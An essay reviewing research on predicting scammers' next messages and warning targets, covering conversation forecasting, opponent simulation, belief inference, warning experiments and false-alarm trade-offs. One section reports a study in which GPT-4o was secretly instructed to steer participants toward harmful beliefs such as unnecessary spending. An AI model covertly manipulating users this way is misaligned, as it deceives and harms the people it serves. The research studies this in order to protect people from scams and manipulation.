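A forecaster may do badly on scams because manipulators are hard to predict or because all conversations are. *OnePred* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about ordinary conversations by having language models predict the next message a user would send to a chatbot. These users mostly want help and have no reason to mislead anyone.

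Chen and colleagues first used another model, GLM-5, to remove conversations in which the next message couldn't be inferred from what came before. It rejected about 80% of the conversations that had passed basic cleaning. They describe most of the rejected conversations as unpredictable, though some were unsafe, unclear or repetitive. Three people who reviewed a sample of 400 agreed with the final decisions 92% of the time.

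Forecasting was hard even in the conversations that remained after screening. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, was scored on the best of three guesses for each conversation. On one public set of conversations, only 38% of its forecasts scored 4 or 5 out of 5, the threshold for matching what the user wanted. Each message was visible when it was screened for predictability, and many things look predictable in hindsight.

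Allowing more guesses made little difference. Gemini's average score out of 100 was 49.2 with one guess, 50.7 with three and 50.9 with five. If it had usually been choosing between a few obvious possibilities, extra guesses should have helped more. Either the users' real questions were not among the obvious possibilities, or the guesses were too similar to each other. Some of the error was avoidable, since training raised Qwen3-8B's share of matching forecasts from 25% to 34%. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to details the model had forgotten and to conversations with several plausible continuations, but they don't say how many errors each explains.

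A conversation can therefore be hard to predict without any deception. The study can't show how much harder deception makes prediction, because a chatbot user may ask about anything, while Daniel wants money or something he can turn into money. He may even be easier to predict than an honest person with no particular goal.

A fairer control would compare manipulators with honest people doing the same job, using the same forecaster and judge. The honest police officers in *SCRIPTMIND* would suit this. If the models predicted an officer's next sentence instead of returning only a label, researchers could compare the officers directly with the scammers who pose as prosecutors.

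## Improving forecasts and using them to warn people

No method can predict a manipulator's random choices, but forecasters also make avoidable mistakes. They may consider only one way the conversation could continue, misread the person they are dealing with, or rely on information they won't have when making real forecasts. Fine-tuning on scam transcripts has improved forecasts of scammers' next moves. Researchers have tested the methods below only on online arguments, negotiations and games, so it is unclear how much they would help with scams.

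### Generating several futures

Models are much better at recognising an attack than at foreseeing one. Zhang and colleagues trained BART, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether discussions between Wikipedia editors ended in offensive speech. It was right 95.5% of the time when it could read the whole discussion, but only 65.4% of the time when the researchers hid the last comment. They therefore had another model write possible endings for BART to read.

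They used Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, and fine-tuned it on real discussions because the safety training of ordinary chat models makes them unlikely to write insults. The model wrote five continuations of each discussion. A classifier then classified the discussion with each continuation attached, and the majority result became the forecast. The table compares this method with direct classification. Half the discussions ended in an attack, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

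| What the model could read | Classifier | Direct forecast | With five continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, all but the last comment | BART | 65.4% | 69.2% |
| Wikipedia, all but the last comment | Mistral | 64.5% | 71.4% |
| Reddit, all but the last comment | BART | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| Reddit, all but the last comment | Mistral | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| Wikipedia, first four comments | BART | 64.1% | 64.9% |
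| Wikipedia, first four comments | Mistral | 61.9% | 62.5% |
| Wikipedia, first two comments | BART | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| Wikipedia, first two comments | Mistral | 56.0% | 54.5% |

The method added three to seven points when only the last comment was missing, but almost nothing when the model had only the first two or four comments. It might therefore improve a warning at turn five, just before Daniel asks for the fee, but these results give little reason to expect it to help at turn three. A common failure was Mistral writing a comment for the wrong speaker, which would be easier to avoid in a conversation between two people.

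A majority vote also discards useful information. Suppose Daniel asks for money in 30% of the continuations that a model could write. A vote over five of them would predict a demand only about 16% of the time, although Ruth would probably want to know about a 30% risk. A warning tool should instead report the share of continuations that contain a demand. It should also generate far more than five, since five can only give estimates in steps of 20 percentage points.

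### Trying out replies on a simulated opponent

Simulated futures can also help a person decide what to write. Tran and colleagues describe ConvoWizard, a tool that shows people in online discussions how likely their conversation is to turn hostile and whether their draft reply would raise or lower the tension. A similar tool could show Ruth how Daniel might respond if she asked for a written contract before sending the form.

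*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind for AI agents that negotiate with the same opponent repeatedly. Agents don't necessarily learn from experience by themselves. When two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained over a sale 20 times, with a record of every earlier round, their results mostly stayed about the same.

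In the new method, the agent generates five strategies before each turn and drafts a message for each. A second model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays the opponent's part. The agent simulates the rest of the negotiation from each draft, then sends the one with the best simulated result.

The researchers tested this method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, in two positions in each of two games. The method improved on the plain model in all 12 comparisons and gained more than any other method tested in 11 of them, though some of its leads were well within the margin of error. Giving the model more time to think, without a simulated opponent, lowered its average result in four of eight comparisons.

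Simulations become less reliable the further ahead they reach. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, Liu and colleagues prove that:

error in the simulated payoff ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

Each ε limits how far the imitation's probabilities can differ from the real opponent's on one turn. If they differ by at most 0.05 on each of the opponent's next four turns, the simulated payoff can be wrong by up to 0.20. A reply with a simulated payoff of 0.6 might then be worse than one with 0.5. The maximum payoff error grows in proportion to the number of turns, which is better than the rapid decline in the chance of predicting an exact sequence.

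Two features of the method would need to change before it could protect Ruth. The imitation learns from earlier negotiations with the same opponent, but Ruth has met Daniel only once, so a tool would need messages he had sent to other people. The researchers also told the imitation to predict responses that favour the agent whenever its prediction was uncertain. This encourages a negotiator to try new approaches, but it could lead a warning tool to predict a contract when Daniel is about to ask for money.

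### Working out who the opponent is

Another approach is to describe the opponent with a fixed set of features. *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) did this for MicroRTS, a simple war game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. The paper described each strategy by six features, such as how many workers gather resources and whether the player attacks or defends. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, filled in the features from a summary of the opponent's moves. A small neural network, trained on 900 results from games between 30 strategies, then estimated which strategy was most likely to beat that opponent.

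The system won 97.0% of its games on average, compared with 52.3% for the same language model with expert tips but no explicit strategy. Xu and colleagues report this as an improvement of 85.35%, which is the relative increase in win rate, not a measure of forecasting accuracy. They don't report how often the language model correctly identified the opponent's strategy. In a separate comparison, removing the neural network lowered the win rate from 92.5% to 85.3%, while removing the expert tips lowered it to 55.0%. Much of the system's success therefore came from advice people had written on how to turn a strategy into moves.

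For scams, the features could be the type of request, the channel, the deadline and whether the manipulator has asked for secrecy. This would let a model learn from scams with different stories.

A fixed list works less well for beliefs, because nobody can label what Daniel believes about Ruth. *EpiAgent* (2026) trains a model to infer hidden information by checking how well each guess predicts the opponent's next move:

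reward = log(probability of the opponent's next move, given the guess and the history)

Suppose the model guesses that Daniel thinks Ruth is ready to pay, and estimates a 60% chance that he would then ask for a fee next. Another guess is that he doubts her interest, which would make the chance 10%. If he asks for the fee, the two guesses receive rewards of −0.51 and −2.30 respectively, so training favours the first guess. The model alternates between this training and learning which actions work best given its guesses.

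The researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in a bargaining game and a simplified form of poker. Each opponent had a secret personality, chosen from three in bargaining and four in poker. Training the model's guesses about this personality as well as its actions raised the average reward from 0.204 to 0.321 in bargaining and from 0.031 to 0.091 in poker. The researchers also gave the trained model either a random personality or the opponent's true one. Across both games and both positions, the model's own guesses achieved 23% to 80% of the improvement from replacing a random personality with the true one.

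These results show that a model can learn something useful about an opponent without being told the answers. But choosing among a few personalities is much easier than working out what a scammer believes. The opponents in training were also copies of the model, so it could predict their behaviour unusually well. A guess can also earn a high reward for the wrong reason. Daniel may ask for the fee on the second day because his script calls for it, whatever he thinks of Ruth.

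#### Leaving out the opponent's identity

A forecaster can also learn to depend on information that it won't have later. Xie and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B predicted computer opponents in hide-and-seek well only when given their type and settings. They then trained two versions of the model further, using the same examples and the same number of updates. One version always received the opponent's details, while the other received them only half the time.

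The researchers tested both versions on 60 new matches without those details. The model that had practised without them had a forecast error of 0.034, which was 31.65% lower than the other model's 0.049. Forecasts improved for the two more sophisticated kinds of belief-forming opponent but got worse for the simplest kind. Against the most sophisticated opponents, the model's advantage over always guessing 50% was too small to be certain. The test used recorded matches, so it doesn't show that the model would play better.

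The same method would be easy to try on scams. *PreScam*'s prompts reveal that every conversation is a scam. Removing that information from half the training examples and adding conversations with honest recruiters would give the model practice at forecasting without being told whether a conversation is a scam, as it will have to in real use.

### Does a forecast make people more suspicious?

An accurate forecast is useful only if the target responds to it. Kim and colleagues tested this in *SCRIPTMIND* by playing a fake prosecutor's call to people in South Korea in 2024. They recruited 98 adults aged 20 to 59, used eight for preliminary work and split the other 90 into three equal groups. Everyone heard the same 40 statements and saw them on a screen. The caller introduced a criminal case, linked the listener to it, said he was recording the interview, asked for bank details and announced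 a summons.

One group received no warnings, and another received a single warning in the fourth stage, when the caller asked for bank details. The forecast group saw predictions of the caller's next statement throughout the call. The predictions came with a sound, the police logo and the message "Warning!! This is a scam call". The researchers showed only predictions that they judged accurate.

After each stage, participants rated the caller from 1 to 7, where 1 to 3 meant investigator, 4 meant unsure and 5 to 7 meant scammer. The table shows the average ratings. The p-value is the probability of differences between the groups at least this large if the type of warning had no effect.

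| Stage of the call | Forecasts | Single warning | No warning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduces the case | 5.63 | 5.40 | 5.07 | .512 |
| 2. Links the listener to it | 5.60 | 4.77 | 4.80 | .159 |
| 3. Sets up a recorded interview | 4.63 | 3.87 | 4.13 | .346 |
| 4. Asks for bank details | 6.27 | 6.00 | 5.23 | .039 |
| 5. Announces a summons | 5.73 | 5.63 | 4.43 | .024 |

The forecast group was the most suspicious at every stage, and the three groups differed significantly in the last two. The results don't establish Kim and colleagues' conclusion that continuous forecasts work better than a single warning. The forecast group's lead over the single-warning group was only 0.27 points in stage four and 0.10 in stage five, and the paper reports no direct test of these differences. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published averages and spreads, run from about −0.5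 to 1.1 for stage four and from −0.9 to 1.1 for stage five, so either kind of warning could have been better. The significant differences among the three groups came mostly from the group without warnings.

The researchers also conclude that a single warning has no significant effect, but they base this on average suspicion over the whole call, including three stages before the single-warning group was warned. That group's average was only 0.40 points higher than the unwarned group's (p = .339). In stage five, its lead was 1.20 points, nearly as large as the forecast group's 1.30.

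The forecast group had its largest leads over the single-warning group in stages two and three, at 0.83 and 0.76 points. These leads weren't statistically significant, but they suggest that the forecasts may have helped mainly by starting the warnings earlier. The experiment can't separate the effect of earlier warnings from that of the predictions, because the forecast group also received more warnings, with a sound and a police logo. A fairer comparison would give two groups the same warnings at the same times and show the predicted statement to only one.

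#### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers told participants beforehand that the call might be a scam, as ethical rules required. The average rating was already 5.37 after the first stage, so these listeners were far more suspicious than Ruth was when Daniel first wrote. Forecasts might help an unsuspecting person more, or that person might dismiss them.

The caller was a recording, so it couldn't respond to the warnings. Kim and colleagues point out that a real scammer might show a forged court document or say that the app often makes mistakes. Daniel could tell Ruth that the company asks all new staff to buy a laptop and that warning apps always misunderstand this request.

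A rating of 6 shows that someone suspects a scam, but it doesn't show whether they would hang up. The researchers planned to study whether participants intended to end the call but report no results for this. Participants also had no money at stake and didn't have to decide whether to pay.

Participants in this experiment heard no honest calls, so a warning that made them suspicious of every caller would have done just as well. They also saw no wrong forecasts, although the best model's predictions scored only 0.68 out of 1 on average. If a tool told Ruth to expect a request for her passport and Daniel asked for $150 instead, she might take the mismatch as a sign that he was genuine.

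### Predicting a tactic isn't predicting harm

Even a correct forecast of Daniel's tactics doesn't show how much they will affect Ruth. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and the UK talk with GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the researchers secretly told the model to steer the person towards something harmful, such as unnecessary spending or emotional dependence on AI. In others, the model had a beneficial hidden aim or no hidden aim. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

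The researchers then had GPT-4o score the conversations with prompts from four earlier studies of manipulation and persuasion. Of the nine measures, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.137. Measures of deception or manipulative strategies had correlations close to zero. This fits Google DeepMind's earlier finding that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict their effect.

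Shen and colleagues also asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to predict each person's final rating. Predicted and actual belief change correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. The models predicted belief change much better than the manipulation measures did, but their errors were still large. GPT-4o, the best of the four, was off by 14 points on average. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, was 20 points. Always predicting the average change would have given an error of about 22 points, because that was roughly the standard deviation of the actual changes.

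The models also had advantages that Ruth's forecaster wouldn't have. Their input included the complete conversation, with the person's replies, and the person's first rating. That rating alone may help predict the change, since someone who starts at 95 can't rise by more than 5 points. Adding details about the person's background and personality didn't consistently improve the forecasts. GPT-4o tended to predict too little change, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 predicted too much, so the same correction wouldn't work for every model.

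The study measured what people said they believed after one conversation with modest stakes, so it can't show how many would have lost money. But it shows why a warning tool needs more than a list of predicted techniques. Even a tool that correctly predicted Daniel's request would need a separate estimate of how likely Ruth is to pay.

### Early alerts and false alarms

A tool that reads Ruth's messages also needs a rule for when to interrupt her. Suppose it monitors 1,000 conversations with recruiters, of which 50 are scams and 950 are honest. These numbers and the error rates below are invented for illustration.

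If the tool decides after turn three, it catches 40 of the 50 scams but raises a false alarm in 10% of the honest conversations. If it waits until turn five, it has more evidence, and the false alarm rate falls to 2%. But by then ten of the scammers have already collected something and left, and the tool catches 36 of the remaining 40.

| | Alert after turn three | Alert after turn five |
|---|---|---|
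| Scams caught in time | 40 | 36 |
| Scams missed or caught too late | 10 | 14 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 30% | 65% |

The early alert reaches four more people in time but also causes 76 more false alarms, or 19 for each additional person. If each of those four people would otherwise lose $150, it saves $600. It is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs less than about $8 in lost time, missed jobs and damaged trust. For a romance scam that could take someone's savings, many more false alarms would be acceptable.

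This calculation assumes that everyone follows the warning, but people may stop listening to a tool that is wrong 70% of the time. If half the targets act on an early alert and 80% act on a late one, the late alert would prevent more losses even though it catches fewer scams, because it would protect about 29 people instead of 20.

The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common scams are. If only 10 of the 1,000 conversations were scams and the error rates stayed the same, about 7% of the early alarms and 27% of the late ones would be right. A tool tested on equal numbers of scams and honest conversations can seem much more trustworthy than it will be in use.

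A false-alarm rate can apply to each check or to each conversation. If a tool checks after every message and each check has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, it would interrupt about 41% of honest conversations within five checks, or about 390 of the 950. Sun and colleagues compared alert times in *PreScam* at a 10% false-alarm rate per check, but only within scams, so that rate doesn't measure how often a tracker would interrupt an honest recruiter.

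Kim and colleagues studied when to raise an alarm in online arguments. A scam tool could also choose between a mild message and a strong one, using a different threshold for each. After turn three, it could tell Ruth, "If he asks you to pay for anything before you start, stop and phone the company." This wouldn't accuse Daniel of anything, and if he were honest, Ruth could carry on. The tool could save its strong alarm for turn five, when the evidence is better and the request is probably one message away.
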